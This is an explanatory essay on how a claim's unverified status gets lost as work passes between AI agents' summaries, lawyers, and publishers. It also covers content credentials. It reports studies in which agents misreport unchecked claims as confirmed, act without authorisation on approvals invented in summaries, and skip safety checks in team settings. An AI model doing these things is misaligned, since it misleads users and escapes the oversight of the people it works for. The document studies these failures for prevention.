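The assumption of independence is probably wrong, because some claims lose their status more easily than others. Suppose that half of all claims lose it 20% of the time at each handoff and the other half never do. The average loss at the first handoff is still 10%, but 66% of claims keep their status after five handoffs instead of 59%. In the extreme case, one claim in ten always loses its status and the rest never do, so 90% keep it however long the chain is. The calculation can also underestimate the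 loss. If a caveat is moved to the end in one summary, it may be easier to cut from the next, and the loss rate would then rise along the chain. When a single summary covers forty claims, one careless rewrite can remove the status from many of them at once.

Measurements of repeated compaction suggest that actual losses differ from what the simple formula predicts. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The rules appeared only in the opening instructions. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 rules out of three, or about 31%. If each compaction independently dropped the remaining rules at that rate, less than 3% would be left after ten compactions, but about 36% remained.

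Differences between models probably explain much of this. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules on average, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. A model that drops nearly everything loses most of the rules in the first summary, while a more careful one can keep a rule through many. To find out how long a status lasts in a particular pipeline, it is therefore better to measure it after five handoffs than to extrapolate from one.

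### How compaction makes open questions look settled

Compaction is a handoff from an agent to itself, and information lost in it is hard to recover. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains that the summary becomes both the agent's only record of the earlier work and the text from which it writes its next summary. Once a summary omits a qualification, the agent can restore it only by finding it somewhere else.

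Salle and colleagues examined 44 sessions in which real users worked with coding agents, and found that 19% of the users' 269 constraints were missing from the next summary. The summaries left out 6% of requirements for what to build, 36% of instructions about how to work, and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. This is probably because an agent can see what it was building from its files, while a rule about how to work may exist only in the conversation. An "unverified" mark is in much the same position, since the agent can carry on without it, but Salle and colleagues didn't count such marks.

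These results come from much stronger models than most of Hu's, and the 44 sessions were real work. Even so, rates vary widely between studies. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested mostly open models that can read less text at once. According to Salle and colleagues, it found that only about 17% of users' constraints survived.

A summary can also change how certain a conclusion looks. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) studies a coding session in which an agent running Qwen3.8-27B had to find out why text copied from a terminal window contained stray line breaks. The agent worked out that an extension could intercept the program's copy function and decided to build one. Before it had written any code, its history was compacted into a summary. It then built something else and wrongly told the user that its original approach was impossible.

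Woolford and Suzuki repeatedly restarted the session from the moment before compaction. With compaction turned off, the agent followed its original plan in all 15 runs. With the coding tool's standard summaries, it did so in 13 of 35. Of those 35 summaries, 26 contained the claim, without qualification, that an extension could not do the job. The model writing the summaries did not receive the agent's private reasoning, which was the only place the agent's decision appeared.

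Reversing a conclusion is distortion, as defined earlier, but several agents then changed the claim's status by treating the summary's verdict as something they had established themselves. One wrote "Confirmed", and another wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no suitable way in. They generally knew they were working from a summary, and some rechecked other details in it, but they didn't keep track of where this claim had come from.

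Woolford and Suzuki's own method did better, keeping the agent to its plan in 24 of 35 runs. It preserves the agent's visible messages word for word and includes an instruction to treat them as earlier claims that need checking. Without that instruction, the agent kept to its plan in 20 of 35 runs. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so most of the benefit may have come from preserving the original words. On GPT-6.1 Terra, a more recent hosted model, a version of the method kept the agent to its plan in 14 of 20 runs, compared with none of 20 for standard summaries. These results all concern one decision in one session, and that decision may be unusually easy to lose. However, the session arose in ordinary use of the researchers' software, with a second model playing the user, and nobody had designed it to make compaction fail.

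Summaries can even create approvals that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines summaries in which agents recorded permissions or rules that their history didn't support. In three sets of 60 runs, agents working from such summaries took unauthorised actions 16, 13 and 11 times, while agents with the full history took none. The gap was narrower in a smaller development set, at 11 of 36 runs compared with 7. Adding a false approval misleads the next reader in the same way as dropping the word "unverified", because both make the work look more trustworthy than it is.

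### Writing each note from the full record

If much of the damage comes from summarising earlier summaries, an agent that returns to the original material should do better. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text-based games whose rules the player has to discover. In one, the player has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and must work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. A designer could state the full rules of any game in 300 characters, and models given such a statement nearly always did well.

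Liu compared a single agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one round each. Every agent in the chain received only a 300-character note from its predecessor. All six models did worse in the chain. After eight rounds, a chain typically did as well as the single agent had done after about four.

Two further versions of the chain show where the loss arose. In one, each new agent received the complete record of the earlier rounds in place of a note. In the other, agents still received a 300-character note, but whoever wrote it could consult the complete record first. With M for the single agent's score, F for the chain that passed on the full record, C for the chain whose writers could consult it, and R for the ordinary chain, the total loss splits into three parts:

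M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

The terms on the right are the losses from changing agents, from compressing the record once, and from compressing it repeatedly. Scores ran from 0 to 5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten worlds where it lost most, the scores were M = 4.24, F = 4.29, C = 3.47 and R = 1.65. Changing agents therefore did not lower the score, while one compression lowered it by 0.82 points and repeated compression by a further 1.82. Writing each note from the full record recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol, 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra.

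Those percentages may exaggerate the benefit because they come from worlds chosen for their large losses. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points it had lost, or about 61%, and the notes did not get longer.

Asking for a better kind of note achieved much less. When Liu told GPT-6.1 Sol to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what remained open, the next agent scored 1.57, compared with 1.65 for an ordinary note. In 1,500-character notes, asking it to state which rules it had verified and what it could not explain gave 3.49, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary note. These scores measure how well the next agent played, not whether it could tell checked rules from guesses, so they aren't evidence against recording a status. But they suggest that a label can't replace evidence that the note leaves out.

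Many mistakes also passed from one note to the next. The two strongest models carried a correct rule into the next note 87–89% of the time, but they repeated a wrong rule 49–60% of the time and corrected it only 16–20% of the time. Wrong rules made up only 4–6% of the facts in later notes, but an agent that inherited one had no earlier record to compare it with.

Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the agent's working text and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. The same practice should help with verification status, although the experiment didn't test that. If one summary drops "unverified" from the permit figure, the next writer can restore it from the research agent's original note. The experiment's worlds are artificial, and records from real projects may be too long to reread at every handoff.

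### Why later agents may not catch the problem

A long chain also gives later agents more chances to notice an error. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and everything earlier agents had written. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported or incorrect content fell from 0.42 after the first agent to 0.27 after the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

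As individual claims passed from one agent to the next, agents corrected 35.2% of them, made 19.4% less wrong, left the errors in 21.3% unchanged, and made the errors in 7.3% worse. They deleted another 11.4%, so part of the improvement in these averages came from writing less.

The fall in the score probably overstates how much the agents corrected one another, because some of the improvement may come from which model wrote the final text. Each model's average score matches the average for its position in the chain, which means GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main experiment and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote last in the three-agent chains. When Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order, chains ending with GPT-5.3 finished at about 0.33, compared with about 0.27 for those ending with LLaMA-3-70B. Even 0.33 is better than GPT-5.3's score when it wrote first, so later agents do seem to remove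 some errors. The experiment did not track verification status, so it doesn't show whether a reader could tell which claims anyone had checked.

Agents in a team may also check less than an agent working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. They could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and cost. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

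The teams' software generally caught fewer sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. Teams were less likely to test the finished system on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. That figure depends on another model's reading of the transcripts. The model had access to each run's outcome, but it had to quote evidence for every judgement.

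The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer finished an assigned part and left the safety of the whole to somebody else. The teams again checked less in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, but checking was clearly linked to results for only one model. Mythos Preview's gap on the news task was only 3 points, so a team's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another.

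Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The best results came when one agent was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any part of it, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The written requirements alone did not make the agents test more often.

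## How people pass on AI work that nobody has checked

People lose track of what anyone has checked much as agents do, and court files record in unusual detail how it happens. When a judge finds an invented case in a brief (a written legal argument), the lawyers may have to explain under oath who wrote the passage, who read it and what each believed about it.

### An outline that became a brief

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a policyholder represented by two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, sued State Farm over its handling of an insurance claim. The two sides disagreed about which internal documents State Farm could withhold. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, asked each side for a brief. His May 2025 order, filed in the Central District of California with the lawyers' sworn declarations attached, lets readers follow the text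 of the policyholder's brief from one person to the next.

On 9 April Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George who was busy preparing for another trial, emailed an outline of the argument to K&L Gates. He had researched it partly with the AI tools CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google's Gemini, but he didn't mention this. Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, drafted the brief from the outline and added cases he had found himself on Westlaw, a database of court decisions. He checked his own cases but not Copeland's, because he had once worked at Ellis George and believed the firm would already have checked the citations in a document it sent.

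Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, gave general comments on the draft. Copeland then said his firm would finalise and file it. Keech presumed this would include checking the citations, while Copeland assumed somebody had already checked them.

| Person | What he received | What he assumed | What would have exposed the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Results from AI research tools | His notes reflected current law | Opening the cited cases |
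| Vahedy | An outline that didn't mention AI | Ellis George had checked its citations | Checking them as he checked his own |
| Keech | A draft brief | The firm that filed it would check it | Asking who would do so, and when |
| Wilner | A signed brief | The cited cases existed and were worth reading | Looking them up, which he did |

Wilner found the cited cases persuasive, so he looked them up. One quotation didn't appear in the decision cited for it, and another decision didn't seem to exist. He emailed the lawyers, who filed a new version that evening without those two references. Vahedy wrote in the covering email that the references had been "inadvertently included" and that the lawyers had since "addressed and updated" them. The new version still contained about half a dozen errors from the AI research. Keech later said he had been confident that the problem was mostly limited to the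 items Wilner had named.

This second handoff was arguably worse than the first. Nothing in the outline showed whether anyone had checked it, but a reader of the email could reasonably conclude that the lawyers had dealt with the brief's citations, when they had dealt only with the two that Wilner had queried. Wilner called the resubmission perhaps the most egregious part of the affair.

When Wilner demanded an explanation, the lawyers checked every citation within three days. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. He threw out the brief, refused the policyholder's request for documents and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He wrote that he had almost included the invented material in one of his own orders.

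AI may not have caused all nine errors. Copeland couldn't say whether a tool had given him false information or he had miscopied correct information, and some of the errors were only incorrect page numbers. The lawyers also argued that the brief had stated the law correctly, even where its support was false. Wilner found this defence weak. A judge who relies on a citation needs to know that a court decided the point, and an invented case is no evidence of that, even if the point is right.

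### A fake case in a court's own order

Wilner caught the errors because he read the cases, but in a California dispute over a dog, invented cases got past both sides' lawyers and the court. Joan Torres Campos asked a family court for shared custody of the dog, Kyra, who lived with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) recounts that Munoz's lawyer introduced the nonexistent cases. Torres's lawyer didn't notice that they were fake, and lost. The same lawyer then drafted the court's written order, repeating the other side's citations, and a court commissioner signed it.

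One of the citations, to a case called *Marriage of Twigg*, had appeared in an article on Reddit, according to the parts of the appeal court's opinion quoted in Techdirt's *A Reddit Post, An AI Hallucination, And Two Lawyers*. The citation went from that article to a lawyer's papers and then to a court order. The case seemed better supported at each step, although nobody had learned anything new about it.

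In *Citation Laundering*, Mixon (2026) gives this process its name because a fake citation gains some authority from each legitimate document it appears in. Mixon, the managing attorney of another California appeal court, explains that the next reader sees a citation that has already been through the legal process, and no longer a Reddit post. Proposed orders are routine in busy family courts, and judges there cannot assume that anyone has verified the citations in them.

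Courts normally count on opponents to find each other's mistakes, but here the opponent copied the mistake. When Torres finally complained about it while trying to revive his appeal, Munoz's lawyer cited *Twigg* again, adding a date and references that were not in the Reddit article. Techdirt's extracts show that neither she nor Munoz explained where these came from. The added details made the invented case look more as if somebody had looked it up.

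The appeal court ruled in March 2026 that the trial court had been wrong to rely on fictional cases. It still left the order in place because the losing side had written it and objected far too late, according to the ABA Journal's *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases*. The Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* reports that the court also fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000 and warned judges to verify authorities before signing orders. AI's role is less certain than in *Lacey*. The cases look like AI hallucinations, but *Twigg* has been traced only as far as the Reddit article.

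### Checks that lawyers wrongly relied on

In 2026, State Farm's outside lawyers cited invented cases in court filings while defending a suit by a homeowner whose house had burned. Jacquelene Robinson of the firm Musick, Peeler & Garrett had prepared some of the filings with Irys, an AI tool for lawyers. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* quotes her explanation to the court that she had wrongly thought Irys was tied to the firm's Westlaw subscription and "performed an internal cite check". After the homeowner's lawyers raised the problem, her review found seven nonexistent cases across eight filings. Kenneth Katel, the lead trial lawyer, told the court he hadn't known that she had used AI.

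Copeland had passed on research without saying that it was unchecked. Robinson believed that hers had been checked, so if a colleague had asked, she might have given a sincere but false assurance. Her mistake is easy to understand, because a properly formatted citation looks the same whether or not anyone has checked it. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* notes that Irys's current documentation describes citation checking as a separate function from research, though this doesn't establish which functions Robinson had or used. Citations from specialised tools still need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

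Asking a colleague to check AI work can create the same false comfort. In a case about layoffs at the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, the lawyer Jason Greaves drafted a motion with Claude and sent it to an associate to fact-check. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* reports that Greaves then looked over the cited cases in general but didn't double-check the quotations, some of which were fake.

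### A correction that kept the false claims

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, shows how an attempt to fix a document can make its errors harder to find. Richard Rollo, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, used the AI search tool Perplexity Enterprise to help draft and condense a brief. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief in January 2026 without checking them himself. Five days later the opposing lawyers told the court that the brief contained made-up citations, quotations and legal propositions.

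Rollo admitted the next day that he had used AI, blamed an oversight in the paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief. According to the judge's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), Rollo had removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the statements. The corrected brief still cited a real case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the claim that people who manage a company's affairs almost always have financial interests aligned with it, but that case concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and contains no such claim. Rollo nevertheless told the court that his authorities were real and supported his arguments.

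With the quotation marks, anyone could search the decision for the exact words and find them missing, but without the marks, someone has to read the decision and judge whether it supports the sentence. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, makes the same distinction when describing the free tools of the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records. A lookup tool can show that a case doesn't exist, but only a careful reading can show that a real case doesn't support the point. Simple checking software would therefore have found fewer problems in the corrected brief, although the brief's account of the law was no more accurate.

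In November the judge fined Rollo $2,500 and spared the firm. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the firm already required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees in the ethics of using AI. Rollo and Copeland both already knew that AI invents cases. Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and Copeland told the court in *Lacey* that he had read his state bar's guidance on AI before the affair began.

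### A reading list and a government report

Chains outside the courts are harder to reconstruct, because the people involved seldom have to give sworn accounts. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a supplement with a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist, though most of those ten were credited to well-known authors. The freelance writer who produced the list with AI told the news site 404 Media that he had not checked it. King Features, which sells ready-made material to newspapers, put the list in the supplement. The *Sun-Times* newsroom did not review the supplement before it went out, and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran it.

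The newspaper's readers had good reason to assume that an editor had looked at the list, since editorial review is a large part of what a newspaper's name implies. In this case, the name showed only who had distributed the list. The writer, the syndicate and both newspapers could all have found the problem by searching for almost any of the titles.

Deloitte charged Australia's employment department about A$440,000 to review the system that applies penalties to welfare recipients, and the department published Deloitte's report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the works it cited did not exist. A revised version in October removed those citations and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and disclosed that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o model. Deloitte repaid part of the fee, and the department said the report's substance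 and recommendations had not changed.

As in *Leiske*, the correction left the claims themselves in question. Rudge noticed that it sometimes replaced a single fake reference with several real ones, and inferred that the original claims hadn't rested on any particular source. Deloitte's staff may have had other grounds for them. But adding references to a finished claim is a poor way to check it, because the writer looks for support rather than evidence against it.

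### What the count of court cases leaves out

The best-known record of such incidents in court is Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It listed 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a legal technology company, took the latest exact count from the database, which listed 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

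The database includes a decision only if a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, apart from a few in which the use of AI was alleged but unconfirmed. The count therefore depends on three things, which can be written as

recorded cases = N × r × d,

where N is the number of filings prepared with AI, r is the share of them that contain invented material, and d is the share of those that a court notices and discusses in a decision Charlotin can find. The count grew more than tenfold in 15 months. That could happen because lawyers became more careless, because more of them used AI, or because judges got better at spotting the results.

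AI use has grown. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of 127,518 civil complaints filed in four county courts in California and Oklahoma. In Santa Clara County, one of the four, the estimated share of complaints by lawyers that showed signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. If other courts saw a similar change, wider use could explain much of the increase in recorded cases without any rise in the error rate. These estimates call for caution because changing one detector's threshold raised the share of a sample it flagged from roughly 10% to roughly 98%. The researchers calibrated their figures using known hallucination cases and warn against applying the figures to individual filings.

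Many cases never reach the database. Matthew Lee, a barrister whose British list had 101 entries in November 2026, suspects that they are the "tip of the iceberg", because many lower-court decisions are never published. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes his comments from a *Guardian* report. The dog-custody order might have escaped notice too if Torres had not tried to revive his appeal. Courts probably also miss errors that take careful reading to find, such as the false account of *Perconti*, more often than they miss citations to cases that don't exist.

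Even a perfect count of hallucinations would miss the unchecked claims that happen to be true. If every citation in Copeland's outline had been accurate, no judge would have had a reason to write about it. Lawyers may pass on far more unchecked research that is correct than invented, but a list of failures can't show how much.

Legal databases have started to warn readers about invented citations that courts have found. When a judgment discusses these citations, Westlaw adds a note near the top, usually within a day or two, warning that they are unverified, probably came from AI and are not the court's own. UNC Law Library reports that both main research platforms now carry such warnings. The warnings should make it harder for a careless researcher to pick up a fake case from the judgment that exposed it.

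### Why people leave the status out

Time pressure explains some of these omissions. Copeland was days away from a trial, and Greaves cited "tight time constraints". In a Delaware federal case, a local lawyer said he had received a brief containing AI-generated authorities at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. But Copeland could have told his colleagues in one line of an email that he had used AI and hadn't checked the results. If people often leave out that line, they must have other motives too.

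Survey results suggest that people pass on AI work without checking it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had hidden their use of it and presented AI-generated work as their own. In the same group, 66% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

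If the first two figures describe the same employees, at least 23% must have done both, because 57% and 66% add up to 123%, and at most 57% could have. The survey doesn't show whether they did both with the same piece of work, which is what would mislead a colleague. It also counts people rather than documents, so somebody who concealed AI use once may count as much as somebody who does it daily. The figures could also be too low, because they rely on people admitting to things their employers may forbid.

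One reason to hide AI use is that disclosing it reduces trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments in which participants judged people or organisations that either disclosed using AI or said nothing about it. For example, students judged a professor, investors judged a fund and clients judged a designer. Disclosure consistently reduced trust, across different wordings and whether it was voluntary or compulsory. They attribute the effect to a feeling that work done with AI is less legitimate, which goes beyond a general dislike of algorithms.

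Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves. But people who hide AI use may never be exposed, so hiding it can still lose them less trust on average. If disclosure reduces trust by d and exposure reduces it by e, this is true whenever the chance of exposure is below d/e. For example, if exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure, a person who cares only about trust will hide AI use unless the chance of exposure is above 50%, and few people who send a memo to a colleague face a risk that high.

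These experiments tested statements that AI was used. They don't show how people would react to a statement that also mentions checking, such as "I drafted this with AI and have read every case it cites". Readers might well respect that more, but a writer who expects to lose trust by mentioning AI at all has a reason to leave out the whole sentence, including the part about checking.

Lawyers sometimes are not candid about their use of AI even when a court questions their filings. Brinsa describes a US Justice Department investigation of a government lawyer who filed fabricated quotations. When the court asked about them, he said he had filed a draft by mistake and did not mention AI. The department's investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. In a separate case, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeal court, fined a lawyer $2,500 after finding that she had not verified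 a brief written largely with AI and had not been forthcoming when the judges asked about it. By that stage, a lawyer who admits to using AI risks a penalty as well as lost trust.

People who want to be honest may also forget what the AI wrote. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 participants to come up with ideas and develop them in writing, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say which ideas and texts had involved AI. They were less likely to be right about work that had involved it. Accuracy dropped most when the idea came from the person and the text from the chatbot, or the other way round.

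Much office work is mixed in this way. Copeland showed a similar uncertainty in a sworn declaration nine days after sending the outline. He could say only that he believed he had started with CoCounsel, and he couldn't tell whether the errors came from the tools or from his own copying. The experiment tested whether people remember who wrote something, not whether they remember if anyone checked it. Still, a person who can't remember which paragraphs came from a chatbot will find it hard to tell a colleague which ones need checking. The safest time to record that text is unchecked is when the AI produces it.

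### Whether these are ordinary failures of diligence

Courts mostly treat these incidents as a familiar kind of carelessness. A US lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law, and cannot delegate that duty to a paralegal or a machine. The federal judge in *Hill v. Workday* (2025) couldn't establish where a fake citation had come from, but didn't need to, because the duty is the same whether a citation comes from AI, Westlaw or a printed textbook. On this view, the remedy is for lawyers to read the cases they cite. In *Lacey*, three lawyers did this within days once Wilner insisted.

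People also came to accept unchecked claims as facts long before language models existed. Greenberg (2009) studied one such claim in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, published in the medical journal *BMJ*. The claim was that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscles produce and are injured by beta amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg mapped every relevant English-language paper in the PubMed database, a network of 242 papers with 675 citations about the claim.

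Four papers with supporting data received 94% of the citations to primary data, while six papers whose data weakened or contradicted the belief received 6%. Many other papers repeated the belief without adding data, and some cited a hypothesis as if it were a fact. Greenberg found the same patterns in successful applications for US government research grants. Like the ministry with the building-permit figure, a reader of the later papers would have had trouble seeing how little support the belief had. All of this happened without AI, among trained researchers whose work had passed peer review.

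Greenberg's study supports the objection that status loss is an old problem, but comparing it with recent cases shows what AI changes. The citation chains Greenberg traced led back to real experiments, even if readers saw only the favourable ones, whereas a case invented by AI has no source at all. An invented case should therefore be easier to catch, since a quick search can expose it, while Greenberg had to map a whole literature. Cases like *Perconti*, in which AI attaches a false claim to a real source, are harder to catch. They closely resemble the old distortions, except that a tool can now produce them in seconds.

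The larger change is that, with AI, a citation is no longer evidence that anyone has seen the source. Before AI, a lawyer could cite a case carelessly or copy the reference from somebody else's brief, but somebody had usually come across the case at some point. Vahedy would have been fairly safe trusting the outline from Copeland, a respected colleague, if Copeland had found the cases by reading them. A polished outline with a page number for every quotation used to be modest evidence of work, and Vahedy had no way of knowing that this outline wasn't evidence of it.

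The objection is right about responsibility, since more diligence would have prevented every one of these failures, but it is less convincing as a plan for prevention. In *Leiske*, the firm had a policy, training and two people assigned to check citations, and the brief still failed. In *Lacey*, Vahedy was diligent about the cases he had found himself, but he didn't know the one fact that would have led him to check the rest. A note on the outline might not have been enough, since many people rely on AI output they know is unchecked, but it would have removed his reason to assume that somebody else had checked them.

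At least one judge has suggested that the recipient should ask for that fact. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the Minnesota attorney general's office filed an expert's declaration without knowing that it contained fake citations. The judge wrote in January 2025 that lawyers may now need to ask witnesses whether they used AI and what they did to verify its output, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorneys May Have to Ask Expert Witnesses* (2025) reports. The second question would need a precise answer, because Robinson could have truthfully answered yes to the first and then said in good faith that Irys had checked the citations.

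## How content credentials attach an origin to a file

In *Lacey*, Vahedy didn't know that part of the outline came from AI, because Copeland hadn't told him. With a content credential, the program that makes a file also records where it came from, so nobody has to remember or choose to disclose it. The C2PA coalition's standard for these records works best for images, audio and video, and it covers provenance rather than whether anyone has verified the content.

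### Signing a new image

Suppose the consultancy wants a cover picture for its housing report. A designer asks an image generator for an empty building site at dusk, and the generator produces a picture with a credential attached. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes what such a credential contains.

The generator first writes assertions, which are structured statements about the file. One of them lists the actions that produced it. For a new picture, the first entry in the list records the action "c2pa.created", the time, and the generator's name and version. The generator identifies the picture as AI's work by setting that entry's "digitalSourceType" field to a web address ending in "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", the standard term for something a trained model made from scratch.

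Another assertion ties the record to this particular picture by means of a hash. A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number, and it always gives the same number for the same file. SHA-256, which C2PA supports, gives a number with 256 binary digits. Changing one pixel produces a completely different number, and the chance that some other file happens to share it is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or 1 in 10⁷⁷. C2PA calls this link the hard binding. (The calculation skips the part of the file that holds the credential, which would otherwise change the hash.)

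The generator then writes what C2PA calls a claim. This is not a claim about the world, like the one about building permits, but a list that refers to each assertion and includes its hash. Finally, the generator signs the list. Digital signing uses two mathematically related keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the list. Anyone can then use the public key to confirm that the signature came from that private key and that the list hasn't changed since. The whole chain is

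picture → hash of the picture, in an assertion → hash of the assertion, in the C2PA claim → signature.

If someone retouches a pixel, the file no longer matches the hash stored in its credential. If they delete "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", the value that marks the file as AI-generated, the edited assertion no longer matches its hash in the C2PA claim. Rewriting the claim to hide the deletion invalidates the signature. These checks make tampering detectable, but they don't prevent it or stop anyone from removing the whole credential.

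A public key alone doesn't identify its owner, so the signer needs a certificate, a document in which a recognised authority links the key to a named organisation or product. Software that checks the file looks for the certificate on a trust list. C2PA runs a programme that tests products and certificate authorities before adding them to its list. C2PA (2025) describes a second list for time-stamp authorities, which confirm that a record existed at a given time. Without that confirmation, a reader has to rely on the date the signer gives.

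### Editing and checking the image

The designer now opens the picture in an editing program, uses an AI tool to remove a crane, and brightens the sky by hand. The program writes a second credential, which begins with "c2pa.opened" and lists the original picture as an ingredient, C2PA's term for an earlier file used to make this one. The entry for the crane has a source type meaning that AI altered existing material, and it can include the coordinates of the altered rectangle. The entry for the sky has the source type "humanEdits". If the designer adds a logo, the logo becomes another ingredient. Each ingredient can have its own credential, so the recorded history can branch like a family tree. The credential can also include the prompt, though C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data.

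The finished file doesn't usually contain the original picture, so nobody can later recompute the original's hash from it. According to C2PA, the editing program therefore checks the original's credential when it adds the ingredient, and records the result. The handoffs in earlier sections lacked this sort of record, which lets later readers see that a check took place and what the result was. But the check covers only the file's history, and readers have to trust that the editing program did it properly.

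The history can also have gaps. If a colleague crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, that program records nothing. When the designer next saves the picture in a supporting program, the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop, even if nobody noticed it. The standard also lets software shorten a long history by replacing a branch of it with a single source-type label. This resembles an agent's compaction but is safer in one respect, because the label sits in a fixed field and no model rewrites it as prose. However, the reader must then rely on the latest signer's claim that AI made the ingredient.

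When the ministry's official receives the finished picture, checking software verifies the signature, looks for the certificate on the trust list, recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the stored one. If everything matches, the picture is the one the editing program signed, and its recorded history starts with an image generator. But if the software showed only the latest action, the official would see that a person had edited the picture and not that AI had made it.

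### Recovering a record that has come off

A screenshot does not include the original file's credential, and some websites remove the credential when they process an upload. C2PA supports two ways of recovering it, but both require someone to have stored a copy of the credential online.

One way to link a picture to its stored credential is an invisible watermark. The generator changes the picture very slightly, in a pattern that people can't see but a decoder can read. The pattern encodes an identifier for the credential and can survive resizing or compression. The other way is a fingerprint, which leaves the picture unchanged. Software computes a "soft hash" from a simplified version of the picture and looks for a match in a database. A soft hash is designed to stay the same after small edits, which would completely change an ordinary hash.

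*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), sets out what a checker can conclude from each combination of credential, watermark and fingerprint. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has a stake in the standard, but the researchers are frank about the weaknesses. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a company creates and signs the media on its own secure servers, uses all three methods and keeps linked databases. Even then, only 20 of the 60 combinations gave high confidence. All 20 follow one of the two routes shown in the first two rows of this table.

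| What the checker finds | What it can conclude | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A valid credential in the file, with a matching hash | The file is unchanged since signing | High |
| No credential, but a watermark pointing to a stored one with a matching hash | The file is an exact copy of the signed one | High |
| A watermark pointing to a stored credential whose hash doesn't match | Somebody has probably edited the file since signing | Low |
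| Only a matching fingerprint | The file may be a version of a known one, and a person should compare them | Lowest |
| None of these | Nothing about where the file came from | None |

The figure of 20 out of 60 counts possible situations, some of them rare, so it doesn't mean that a third of real files would give a clear answer. Young and colleagues expect most files to fall in the last row until credentials become more common.

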